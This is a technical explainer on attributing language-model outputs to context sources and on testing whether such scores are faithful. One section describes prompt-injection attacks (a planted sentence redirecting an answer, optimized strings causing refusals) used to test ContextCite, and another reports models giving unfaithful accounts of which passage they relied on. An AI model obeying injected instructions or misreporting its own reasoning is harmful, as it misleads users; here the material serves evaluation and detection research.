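These shortcuts approximate leave-one-out scores, so they share that method's main weakness of giving low scores to duplicated information. When two news reports both say the bridge opened in March, each has an exact score of 0.01, and a perfect approximation would give the same result. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the context before starting.

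Grouping sentences helps only if the copies are in the same paragraph. Removing that paragraph then removes both reports and gives a score of 2.94. If the reports are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs will rank low, and AttriBoT may discard them. If it keeps only one, that report's score rises from 0.01 to log(0.94 / 0.05), or 2.93, because the shortened context no longer contains the other copy, so two nearly identical reports could get very different results.

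Comparing the answer's probability in the full and shortened contexts can detect the more serious of these errors. The software has to calculate the probability in the shortened context anyway, before it removes any sentences. If "March" has a probability of 0.95 in the full context but 0.05 in the shortened one, the discarded paragraphs must have contained something important, and the user can keep more of them and try again.

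### Estimating every score from a fixed number of runs

AttriBoT greatly reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out, but the number of runs can still grow with the number of sources. Liaw and colleagues developed a method that avoids this growth under an assumption called stability. For a given accuracy, it can estimate every source's score with a number of runs that doesn't depend on the length of the context, although each run still takes longer on a longer text.

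The method uses the weights described earlier, which can partly or fully block attention to a source. As the weight of one source rises from 0 to 1, the answer's log-probability follows a curve from its value with the full context to its value without that source. Liaw and colleagues estimate the value at the end of each curve from the slope, curvature and higher derivatives at its start.

A single backward pass through the network, as used in training, gives the slopes for all the sources. The curvature is harder to get because the slope for one source also depends on the weights of the others. The method therefore shifts all the weights at once in a random direction and measures how each slope changes.

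Suppose there are two sources and we change their weights by g₁ and g₂. The slope for the first source changes by

−1.0 g₁ + 0.4 g₂

We want the effect of the first source's own weight, which is −1.0. If g₁ and g₂ are each 1 or −1 at random, multiplying the change by g₁ gives either −0.6 or −1.4. The average is −1.0 because the second source's effect cancels. With 1,000 sources, the same random direction gives an estimate for each one, so we don't need 1,000 separate measurements.

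The general version is a Taylor series, which adds up the contributions of the slope, the curvature and so on:

φ(e_i) ≈ φ(0) + Σ_r T_r(i)

T_r(i) = average over g of [ D_r(i, g) · (ḡ_i)^(r−1) / (r − 1)! ]

Here φ(0) is the log-probability with the full context, φ(e_i) is the log-probability without source i, and r runs from 1 to a chosen limit N. D_r(i, g) is the order-r coefficient measured once in the direction of source i and r − 1 times in the random direction g, and ḡ_i is the complex conjugate of g_i. The random numbers are complex instead of 1 or −1 so that the unwanted terms also cancel at the higher orders.

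#### The stability assumption

The estimates are noisy for sources that interact strongly with many others, so the method also estimates how noisy each score is and calculates the noisiest scores exactly by removing the source. This saves runs only if few sources need the exact calculation.

Stability ensures this by requiring that higher-order effects fade quickly and that their combined size doesn't grow with the context. Formally, for every positive number B and every order r ≥ 1,

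‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

The left side is the square root of the sum of all squared order-r coefficients, including those that involve several different sources. The bound α(B) must not grow with the number of sources.

If this holds, the method can estimate all the scores to within ε · α(4), with high probability, in a number of runs proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

Halving the permitted error ε slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Adapting Gunn's earlier method for training data would take a number of runs that grows with log(n) / ε² for n sources. Liaw and colleagues also prove that any method that learns about the model only through runs of this kind needs at least as many runs as theirs, up to a constant factor, unless it removes each source in turn. The proof doesn't rule out a faster method that uses the network's internal structure.

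Each of these runs takes more computation and memory than an ordinary one because it also has to compute higher-order derivatives. If the series stops at order N, the computation grows by a factor of roughly N log N and the memory by a factor of N. For ε = 1/16 and a 99% chance of success, the constants in the proof lead to a requirement of about 19,500 runs, so the guarantee would save runs only with more sources than that. Far fewer runs may be enough in practice, since the constants in proofs like this are often larger than necessary.

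#### A test with twelve passages

Liaw and colleagues tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using a prompt with 12 short passages. One passage described a coating that turns blue when heated, and the question was what colour it turns. The coefficients shrank in magnitude across the four orders they measured, as stability requires. With eight random directions per trial, the method's estimates varied less than those of the adapted earlier method.

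They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that removing each of the 12 passages directly might have been faster. They computed the exact score of the passage containing the answer and used the new method only for the other 11, which were all irrelevant. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method estimates a large score.

The approximation may be less accurate for large scores. Suppose one attention head gives a source a share s of its attention. If the source's weight is w, the formula for blocking attention changes this share to s(1 − w) / (1 − sw). When w is 1, the share should be zero, but a Taylor series that stops at order N gives s^(N+1). If s is 0.60, a fourth-order series gives 0.08, which is fairly close to zero. If s is 0.95, it gives 0.77, so the source keeps most of its attention. A whole network has many heads and layers, so this calculation doesn't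 give the error in its output, but it suggests that the approximation may be least reliable for the sources that the model attends to most.

### When the model returns only text

Without token probabilities, users can't re-score the original answer. They can instead compare the texts the model writes with and without a source, or calculate the probabilities with a different model.

#### Turning the output into a number

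Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compare texts. Their method, MExGen, has the model write a new output for each altered context and converts that output into a number with a function they call a scalarizer. The available scalarizers include

- the similarity between embeddings of the new and original outputs
- BERTScore, which matches the individual tokens of the two outputs by their embeddings
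- BARTScore, the probability that another language model, BART, gives to the original output after reading the new one
- the odds, according to a model trained to judge logical relations, that one output follows from the other

Comparing output texts misses any change in probability that doesn't change what the model writes. In the museum example, removing the sentence about cleaning lowers the probability of "Monday" from 0.80 to 0.60. A model that always writes its most likely answer would still write "Monday", so the cleaning sentence would score zero. The scores also depend on the scalarizer. A similarity score may barely distinguish "The museum closes on Monday" from "The museum closes on Tuesday" because the wording is nearly identical, even though the answers differ.

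MExGen limits the number of model runs by scoring sentences first and then dividing only the most important ones into phrases or words. Suppose a context has 200 sentences of 20 words each, and the user wants word-level scores for three of them. Leave-one-out would need 200 altered contexts to score the sentences, then 257 more to score the 60 words and the 197 remaining sentences. Testing every word would need 4,000. Unlike AttriBoT, MExGen keeps the less important sentences in the context, so the word scores still measure the effect of changing the full text.

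MExGen can use leave-one-out for these scores, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues also developed C-LIME, which fits a linear surrogate. C-LIME alters only a few sources at a time and limits the number of runs to a multiple of the number of sources, such as ten times as many. That is too few runs to find most duplicates. If each of 2,000 runs changes three of 200 sentences at random, a particular pair of sentences is changed together in only 0.3 runs on average.

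The evaluation altered the top-ranked parts of each input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how much the output changed. Higher numbers in the table are better. PartitionSHAP is a Shapley-based method from the SHAP library.

| Task and model | Output measured by | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | Log-probability | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
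| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | Log-probability | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | Log-probability | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | Text | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | Text | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

C-LIME beat leave-one-out by 12–16% when only text was available and by 2–4% with log-probabilities, possibly because a single change to the input often leaves the output text almost the same, while several changes together are more likely to affect it. But the text-only tests also used a different model, so the table doesn't establish the cause.

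Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities when they are available, because scores based on them did well under every output measure in the evaluation. Among the text-only scalarizers, BERTScore came closest to reproducing those results. In a separate survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners judged explanations based on BERTScore to be more faithful than those based on log-probability, but their judgments don't show which explanations were correct. In the 2025 version of their paper, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also report that MExGen's explanations were more faithful than language models' explanations of their own answers.

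#### Comparing many sampled outputs

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare many outputs to separate the effect of a changed prompt from the randomness of sampling:

1. Sample a set of outputs from the original prompt.
2. Replace one token with another whose embedding is close to it, and sample a second set.
3. Convert all the outputs into embeddings.
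4. Compare the differences between the two sets with the differences within each set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other similar tokens, and average the results.

For step 4 they use the energy distance, which is

E = 2A − B − C

If we measure the difference between two outputs by the distance between their embeddings, A is the average distance between an original output and a new one. B and C are the average distances within the original set and within the new set. If A is 0.30, B is 0.20 and C is 0.22, the energy distance is 0.18. If the replacement has no effect, all three averages should be about equal and the energy distance close to zero. The method also gives a p-value for each token, but in a 50-token prompt, two or three tokens would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

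In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks for legal advice and the model's output is sensitive to a person's name, which should be irrelevant. The method works well here because an auditor may care about any change in the answers. It is less suited to explaining one particular answer, because the energy distance doesn't show whether a token made that answer more or less likely, and replacing a token with a similar one doesn't show what would happen without it.

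With three replacements per token and 20 outputs per version, a 50-token prompt requires 3,020 generated outputs, compared with 51 scoring runs for leave-one-out. Twenty outputs per version are still far too few to detect a small effect.

#### Scoring a closed model's answer with an open one

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) avoids repeated calls to the closed model, GPT-4o mini, which generates the answer only once. Qwen-8B, an open model, then calculates how the probability of that fixed text changes when parts of the prompt are missing. A linear surrogate fitted to these results gives the scores, with each perturbed prompt weighted by its similarity to the original, as in LIME. The final scores are absolute values, so they don't show whether a source supported or opposed the answer.

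One test compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, which has the closed model write a new answer for every altered prompt. It measured how well each method identified the five words labelled as most influential in each of 50 short questions. RoPE-LIME had an AUROC of 0.563, slightly above the chance level of 0.5, and gSMILE had 0.431, which is below it.

The results were better on HotpotQA, where the sources were sentences. For contexts of 9 to 11 sentences, RoPE-LIME reached an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.498 for leave-one-out. For the 24 examples with at least 12 sentences, it reached 0.815, compared with 0.566. Picov and Goru chose the best of several sampling settings for each length using the same examples, so these scores are higher than they would be on new examples. In the longest group, the next-best setting reached only 0.683.

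A more basic limitation is that they compared the scores with human labels, not with what GPT-4o mini relied on. The scores show which sentences make the answer likely for Qwen-8B. The two models may have learned different facts and may use the same passage differently, and Liu and colleagues found that stand-in models from another model family were less accurate. A user can check the top-ranked sentence by removing it and asking the closed model the question several more times. If the answer stays the same, the closed model may not have relied on that sentence, even if the open model did.

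## Testing whether the scores are faithful

Attribution scores are faithful to the extent that they match what the model's output depends on. Nobody can observe that dependence directly, so most tests change the context and compare the effect with the one expected from the scores. A quick check on a single explanation is to remove the top-ranked sentence and see whether the answer changes. Researchers use the same idea to test attribution methods in general.

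### Removing or keeping the top-ranked sources

The museum prompt is small enough to show how the main tests work. The table gives an invented probability of "Monday" for every combination of its three sentences.

| Sentences present | Probability of "Monday" |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.80 |
| Closing day and cleaning | 0.88 |
| Closing day and café | 0.60 |
| Cleaning and café | 0.05 |
| Closing day only | 0.75 |
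| Cleaning only | 0.20 |
| Café only | 0.02 |
| None | 0.14 |

Leave-one-out ranks the closing day first (2.77), then the cleaning (0.29) and the café (−0.10). Cohen-Wang and colleagues test such a ranking with the top-k log-probability drop:

drop(k) = log p(y | C) − log p(y | C without the k top-ranked sources)

The drop is 2.77 for k = 1 and log(0.80 / 0.02), or 3.69, for k = 2. If two methods rank the same sources differently, the method with the larger drop has found the more influential group.

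A deletion curve plots the probability as sources are removed one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. In this example, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.14. An insertion curve starts from an empty context and adds the sources in the same order, giving 0.14, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.80. Researchers usually compare the areas under the curves. With straight lines between the points, the average height is 0.18 for deletion, where lower is better, and 0.70 for insertion, where higher is better. Reversing the ranking swaps the two averages.

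DeYoung and colleagues introduced a related pair of measures in 2020:

comprehensiveness = p(y | C) − p(y | C without the top-ranked sources)

sufficiency = p(y | C) − p(y | top-ranked sources only)

If we count only the closing day as top-ranked, comprehensiveness is 0.75 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good ranking should have high comprehensiveness and a small loss in sufficiency. (Some papers subtract the loss from 1, so that higher is better for both.)

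Low comprehensiveness doesn't always mean the ranking is bad. With the two news reports about the bridge, removing either one lowers the probability of "March" by only 0.01, so no ranking can have a comprehensiveness above 0.01 when only one source is removed. These measures are therefore more useful for comparing methods on the same prompts than for judging one method by its absolute result.

#### Soft versions

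Comprehensiveness and sufficiency require a cut-off between top-ranked sources and the rest. The soft versions that Zhao and Shan used to evaluate ReAGent avoid this by randomly setting part of every token's embedding to zero. The sufficiency test keeps each number in a token's embedding with probability s, the token's attribution score, and the comprehensiveness test keeps it with probability 1 − s. A token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its embedding in the sufficiency test and about 10% in the comprehensiveness test.

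Zhao and Shan found that the target's own probability was too sensitive for this purpose, because it often fell almost to zero whichever tokens the test blanked. They therefore compare the whole next-token distributions before and after, using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

H = √( ½ Σ_j (√p(j) − √p′(j))² )

soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H_remove / H₀

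H₀ is the distance between the predictions from the full text and from an input of zeros. H_keep and H_remove are the same distance, but with the partly blanked text from each test in place of the zeros.

These results depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 rank two tokens the same way as 0.6 and 0.4, but the tests would blank different amounts of each token. ReAGent's scores add up to one, so in a prompt of 36 tokens the average score is about 0.03. Unless the software rescales the scores first, the sufficiency test would blank about 97% of the input and the comprehensiveness test about 3%. Differences between methods could then partly reflect how each one scales its scores.

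#### Predicting random removals

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, uses random subsets of the sources instead of the top of the ranking. For each subset, the predicted effect is the sum of the scores of the sources present. The LDS is Spearman's rank correlation between these sums and the target's actual probabilities:

LDS = ρ( actual probabilities, sums of scores )

For the eight combinations in the museum table, the leave-one-out scores have an LDS of 0.98. The only error is that the summed scores rank the context with just the cleaning and café sentences (0.19) above the empty context (0), although "Monday" is more probable with the empty context.

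Because the LDS compares only ranks, it can miss large errors in the size of the scores. The two news reports have leave-one-out scores of 0.01 each. These scores rank the prompts with both reports, one report and neither in the right order, so the LDS is a perfect 1. But the scores add up to 0.02, while removing both reports lowers the log-probability by 2.94. The LDS would fall only if the prompt contained other sources whose scores were larger than 0.01 but whose real effects were smaller than 2.94.

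### Why these tests are partly circular

A test that deletes text favours methods that delete text in the same way. The clearest case is the top-k drop with k = 1, where the drop from deleting a source is that source's leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out therefore always picks the source with the largest drop, which is why Cohen-Wang and colleagues call it an oracle for this test.

A perfect result of this kind doesn't show whether deletion distorted the scores. In the example about Maria, deleting "Lisbon" gave a score of 3.06, part of which may have come from the broken phrase "was born in, so". A test that deletes "Lisbon" again will produce the same drop and appear to confirm the score.

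The guarantee holds only for k = 1. Suppose the bridge prompt has a third sentence, and removing it lowers the probability of "March" from 0.95 to 0.90. Leave-one-out ranks this sentence first, with a score of 0.05, and one of the reports second. If removing these two sources lowers the probability to 0.89, the log-probability drops by only 0.07, compared with 2.94 for removing both reports.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with k = 1, 3 and 5 on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With only 32 runs per example, it matched or outperformed leave-one-out. Since it can't beat leave-one-out at k = 1, any advantage in the top-k test must come from k = 3 and 5. The LDS test favors ContextCite because it measures how well scores predict the effects of random deletions, which is what ContextCite fits its scores to do. Testing on new random subsets shows that the scores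 also predict deletions outside the original runs, but not that deletion is a good way to study the model.

Liu and colleagues compare AttriBoT's scores with exact leave-one-out scores. This is reasonable because AttriBoT is meant to approximate those scores, but it can't show whether leave-one-out is itself faithful.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means the scores predict the effects of a specified set of changes to within a chosen tolerance. Validity means the model's training prepared it for inputs with those changes. Leave-one-out has perfect agreement for single deletions, so the dispute is about validity. The paper concludes that perturbation methods fail this condition because they use out-of-distribution inputs. That conclusion is too broad, since deleting a paragraph or replacing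 "puppy" with "kitten" can leave an ordinary text.

#### What to match and what to change

A fair test must measure the same quantity as the scores. Nguyen recommends altering the sources that could receive credit, keeping everything else fixed, and reading the same number from the model as when the scores were calculated. In the door example, the sentence with the code had a direct influence of 0.01 and a total influence of 2.07. If a researcher calculated direct influence but let the model write a new restatement during the test, the correct score of 0.01 would look like a serious error.

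The test should use a different replacement rule from the one used to calculate the scores. For example, a researcher can calculate scores by deleting sources, then test them by replacing sources with a placeholder or a natural substitute. If the top-ranked sources still have the largest effects, the ranking is less likely to be a product of deletion. If they don't, at least one of the two rules is distorting the result, and testing with a third rule may help identify which.

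Zhao and Shan calculated ReAGent's scores with replacement words from RoBERTa and then tested them with a different kind of change, blanking parts of embeddings. Integrated Gradients, one of the competing methods, starts from an input of zeros, which is closer to blanking, so ReAGent's lead is unlikely to come from a similarity between its scoring method and the test. But a partly blanked embedding doesn't correspond to any word, so the test gives the model unnatural input.

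### Tests with fluent counterfactuals

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh built a test that uses a different replacement rule and keeps the text natural. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the words that an attribution method ranks highest. The fewer words the editor has to rewrite to change the prediction, the more faithful the method is supposed to be.

They trained the editor on texts with known labels, such as positive and negative film reviews. For each text, they hid between 5% and 50% of the tokens at random and showed the editor the damaged text, its label and the original. The editor learned to fill the gaps in a way that suits the label. The test then has five steps:

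1. Record the predicted label and the second most likely label, which serves as the foil.
2. Use an attribution method to rank the tokens by how much they favour the predicted label over the foil.
3. Hide the top 10% of tokens and have the editor fill the gaps to suit the foil.
4. If the prediction doesn't change, hide another 10% and try again, up to a limit of 50%.
5. Average the percentage of hidden tokens over 200 texts.

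Few of the rewritten texts exceeded the threshold for unusual text described earlier. For the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the share was 1–3% for texts rewritten by the two Pythia editors and 6–11% for those rewritten by GPT-J, the largest editor at 6 billion parameters.

The table shows the average percentage of tokens hidden for two perturbation methods and for a random ranking. Lower is better. The ranges cover the three editors. Erasure zeroes one token's embedding at a time.

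| Model and dataset | Erasure | Kernel SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, review sentences | 33–37 | 44–46 | 44–46 |
| Fine-tuned, full reviews | 33–34 | 43–44 | 43–44 |
| Fine-tuned, news topics | 42–43 | 44–47 | 44–46 |
| Instruction-tuned, review sentences | 41–42 | 44 | 44–45 |
| Instruction-tuned, full reviews | 43–44 | 43–44 | 45–46 |
| Instruction-tuned, news topics | 40–46 | 37–46 | 39–45 |

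Erasure clearly beat random rankings on film reviews for the fine-tuned model. Its advantage was much smaller for the instruction-tuned model and disappeared on news topics. Kernel SHAP was close to random for the fine-tuned model, possibly because it needs many runs to separate the effects of dozens of tokens. The differences also look smaller because a text whose label never changes counts as 50%.

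#### How the ranking of methods changes

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also ranked the attribution methods for each text using seven replacement rules: the three editors, deletion, the unknown-word token, the mask token and blocked attention. For the fine-tuned model, all seven rules produced similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors still agreed with one another, but the rankings from the other rules had low correlations. Changing how the test removes words could therefore change which method appears most faithful.

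They suggest that the disagreement arises because the other rules create out-of-distribution inputs. This fits their measurements of how unusual the texts were, but agreement among the editors is weaker evidence that they are right. All three had the same training procedure and instruction to steer the text towards the foil, so they may share errors.

Steering the text towards the foil can also reward a method for ranking the wrong word first. In "The film is great", an editor can reverse the prediction by replacing "is" with "isn't". A method that ranks "is" first would do well, even if the original prediction rested on "great". The test therefore partly measures which words can most easily be changed to reverse the prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model whose prediction it is meant to change. They tested only classification.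 Applying the method to open-ended answers would require choosing a foil for each answer and editing much longer texts.

### Planting a known cause

Another approach is to plant a cause in the context and check whether the method finds it. This has an advantage over ordinary deletion tests because removing the planted text restores the original, natural document.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to change what the model writes. In one example, the context is an article about a Transformers comic book, and the user asks what transformers are. An inserted sentence tells the model to write about the neural network instead. The researchers report that ContextCite ranked the injection as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, though results varied by type of attack.

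| Attack | Model | Successful attacks tested | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instructions | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Optimized string that causes a refusal | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Optimized text around an instruction | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 98.8% | 100% |

The combined success rate for the three attacks is about 95%, but more than two thirds of the cases come from the attack that was easiest to find. The samples for the other two attacks are too small for precise estimates. For instance, 18 successes out of 20 would not be surprising if the true rate were only 75%.

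In one failure, the injection told the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a Japanese player. The model took most of its answer from the article and added an incorrect reference to 10-ball, and ContextCite ranked the injection in the top three but not first. In another, the model refused to summarize an article about a lake in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The test counted this as a mistake, but the score was probably right, because the model refused even without the planted text.

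#### Why an obvious cause is an easy test

A successful injection usually has a much larger effect than anything else in the context. Suppose removing it lowers the probability of the response from 0.90 to 0.0001, for a score of 9.1, and the next source scores 0.5. A method could be wrong by 3 on both scores and still rank them correctly. If two ordinary sentences score 0.4 and 0.3, an error of 0.2 in just one of the scores could reverse their order.

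A single injection also avoids the problems that make attribution difficult, such as duplicated facts and sentences that affect the output only in combination. Plain leave-one-out would find most of these injections too, so finding them is weak evidence about which method to use for subtle influences. A harder test could plant weak hints, the same hint in two places, or two halves of an instruction in different paragraphs.

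Ranking the injection first is also not enough to detect an attack, because even a context with no malicious text has a top-ranked source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose having a person inspect the top-ranked sources, which avoids the problem for a single document. An automatic alarm would need a threshold and a count of false alarms on clean documents.

### Agreement with human judgments

Some researchers compare attribution scores with sentences that people have marked as important. This measures plausibility, meaning how reasonable an explanation looks to people. The annotators mark what a person would need to answer the question, usually without any information about the model.

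A faithful method can disagree with human annotators in either direction. Annotators would mark the pandas documentation even if the model already knew the command and hardly used the passage. They would find no support for the claim that 24 patients enrolled, although the model made that claim because it misread a sentence.

A method can match human judgments without using the model being explained. Cohen-Wang et al. and Liu et al. both include a baseline that uses a separate small model to compare the embedding of each source with the embedding of the answer. This baseline would give the same scores if a different language model had written the same answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore prefer to test faithfulness on datasets without human attribution labels.

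Models' descriptions of their own behaviour can also be unfaithful. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compares these descriptions with how the model answers when a passage is removed. On a set of multiple-choice questions, a model not trained on such comparisons credited the passage in 98% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, but also in 65% of the cases where it hadn't. Models trained on them credited influential passages in 86–92% of cases and the others in 21–38%. Each passage was labelled as influential or not from a single answer without it, so some labels may be wrong, but the results show that a believable citation can often fail a removal test.

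### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A method can also have attractive mathematical properties and still fail to answer its user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the example and its average output on a baseline, such as the training data or an input of zeros:

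Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

For a model whose output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, a linear method, in the sense used here, gives each feature the score it would get from its own term alone.

The theorem concerns how the output behaves when one feature changes near its current value. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to two tasks:

- In algorithmic recourse, a user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature, such as a credit score, would improve the result.
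- In spurious feature identification, a user wants to know whether the output is sensitive to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

Models with one feature, set to 0 in the baseline and 1 in the example, show the difficulty. In model A, the output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and keeps rising beyond that. In model B, the output climbs from 0 to 0.9, then falls to 0.5 when the feature reaches 1, and keeps falling. Completeness requires a score of 0.5 in both cases, although a small increase in the feature from 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B. A third model could have the same output at 0 and 1 but change steeply around 1. Its score would be zero, even though the output is sensitive to the feature.

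Linearity extends this example to models that add up the effects of many features. The theorem is that, for sufficiently flexible models, no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. It applies to neural networks, which are easily flexible enough, but not to linear models, on which most attribution methods work correctly.

This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be useful for particular models. Bilodeau and colleagues also report average-case failures, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. As an example of the risk, they cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

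#### What follows for language models

The theorem requires features that can take a range of values, as the numbers in an embedding can. It doesn't apply directly to sources that are only present or absent, but Shapley values for such sources can fail in much the same way. In the earlier example, five sources had the same Shapley values both when deleting one would do nothing and when deleting one would destroy the whole effect.

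Integrated Gradients can also fall outside the theorem if it isn't complete in practice, meaning its scores don't add up to the change in output. Nguyen found this with OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can switch suddenly along the path from the baseline to the input, causing jumps in the output that the gradients miss. Even with 200 steps along the path, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change. The gap correlated only weakly with how well the rankings did in deletion and insertion tests (−0.26 and −0.22). Checking that scores add up is therefore a weak test of faithfulness, and scores that fail it can still rank tokens usefully.

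Leave-one-out falls outside the theorem because it isn't complete. In the museum example, its scores add up to 2.96, but removing all three sentences lowers the log-probability by only 1.74. It can still fail at the tasks in the theorem. With one feature, leave-one-out also subtracts the baseline output from the example's output, so it gives models A and B the same score of 0.5 and can't distinguish them either.

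The score is reliable for a narrower question, which is how the target's probability changes when someone removes this source, in this way, from this context. This is an example of the approach Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, defining the task first and then running the model on the changes that matter for it. A user who wants to know whether the model copies the closing day from the museum prompt can't tell from the score of 2.77, but can find out by replacing "Mondays" with each of the other six days and checking whether the most likely answer changes to match.

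## How the results compare with gradients and attention weights

Removing text measures a source's influence directly, but it takes extra model runs. Gradients and attention weights usually take less computation because one or two passes through the network can score every token. The three methods also measure different things, so a source can score high with one and near zero with another even when both scores are calculated correctly.

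### Three ways to turn a gradient into a score

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Let f be the number we want to explain, such as the target's log-probability, and let e_i be the embedding of token i. The gradient of f with respect to e_i has one entry for each dimension of the embedding, so an attribution method has to reduce it to a single score for the token.

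The gradient norm is the length of this vector:

G(i) = ‖∂f/∂e_i‖

The norm of the gradient with respect to a token's embedding is the fastest rate at which a tiny change to that embedding could change f. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token made the output more or less likely.

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

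GI(i) = e_i · ∂f/∂e_i

This is an estimate of what removal would do. If f changed along a straight line as the embedding shrank to zero, the total change would be the slope times the distance, so

f(with e_i) − f(with zeros in place of e_i) ≈ e_i · ∂f/∂e_i

The left side is the leave-one-out score when a token's embedding is replaced with zeros. The right side is a first-order estimate of that score, which one backward pass computes for all tokens.

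Integrated Gradients measures the slope at many points instead of one. It starts from a baseline input e′, usually all zeros, and moves every token towards its real embedding at the same time:

IG(i) = (e_i − e′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂e_i at (e′ + t(e − e′)) dt

Software approximates the integral with an average over a fixed number of steps, such as 20 or 200. For smooth functions, the scores from the exact integral add up to f(e) − f(e′), a property called completeness.

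The choice of baseline matters here just as the choice of replacement rule does for removal. The points between the baseline and the real input also don't correspond to any text, so Harbecke and Alt's objection to zero embeddings applies to almost the whole path. Nguyen cites two methods that replace the straight path and get different scores as a result.

### When the output is already near its limit

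A small example shows how far these numbers can differ. Suppose two sources, a and b, both support an answer. Each has the value 1 when it is present and 0 when it is missing, and the probability of the answer is

p = sigmoid(4a + 4b − 2)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). With both sources present, p is 0.998. With one it is 0.881, and with neither it is 0.119.

| Method | Score for a |
|---|---|
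| Gradient, or gradient times input | 0.010 |
| Removing a | 0.117 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.439 |

The gradient is small because p is saturated, meaning it is so close to 1 that making a source slightly stronger or weaker barely changes it. The score of 0.010 is correct for tiny changes, but the effect of removing *a* is about 12 times as large.

Integrated Gradients also covers the part of the path where p rises quickly. As both sources go from 0 to 1 together, the gradient for a peaks at 1.0 when each source is at 0.25, then falls to 0.010 at the end. The resulting score for a is 0.439, half of the total rise from 0.119 to 0.998. This is a's share of the joint effect and, in this symmetrical case, also its Shapley value. The score doesn't predict the effect of removing a alone.

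The right value is therefore 0.117 for deciding whether to delete source a and 0.439 for dividing credit between the two sources. The gradient is useful for finding which inputs the output is most sensitive to at this exact point, but a source with a low gradient may still have affected the output.

Gradients can also overestimate the effect of removal. If p = sigmoid(20a − 20), then at a = 1, p is 0.5 and the gradient is 5. The linear estimate is that p falls by 5 when a goes to 0, although a probability of 0.5 can't fall by more than 0.5.

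Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of output. If we explain the log-odds of the first example instead of the probability, the output is 4a + 4b − 2, and all the methods give a score of 4. They agree because the final sigmoid is the only curve in the example. A language model has many layers with their own flat and steep regions, so changing the output score can't remove all of the disagreement.

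### What attention weights leave out

The simplest attention score for a token is the average weight it receives across all heads and layers while the model generates the target. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score a sentence by adding up the averages for its tokens. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, instead follows attention from layer to layer. If the last position gives 0.5 of its attention to position 4, and position 4 gave 0.6 of its own to position 2 one layer earlier, this path adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to the score of position 2. The method adds up all such paths and allows for information that bypasses attention.

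A token with a high attention weight can still have little influence, because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the second a vector of length 0.40. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed using the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

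Information also moves between positions before later layers use it. In the museum prompt, an early layer might copy information about "Mondays" to the sentence's full stop. A later head could then get the closing day by attending to the full stop. Scoring single tokens by attention would credit the full stop, but scoring whole sentences would still identify the right sentence.

Attention sinks distort the scores further, because the first token can come top in a plain average even if it contributes almost nothing.

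Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out another limitation, which no correction for value vectors would fix. Attention helps produce the whole next-token distribution, and the model then draws one token from it. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to text that supports both. The attention weights at that step are the same whichever word it draws, so they can't explain why it wrote "cat" instead of "dog".

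### The debate over attention as explanation

Much of the scepticism about attention goes back to Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper. *Attention is not Explanation* studied text classifiers made from recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. The attention weights often correlated poorly with gradients and with the effects of leaving out words. Jain and Wallace could also often substitute very different attention weights and get nearly the same prediction.

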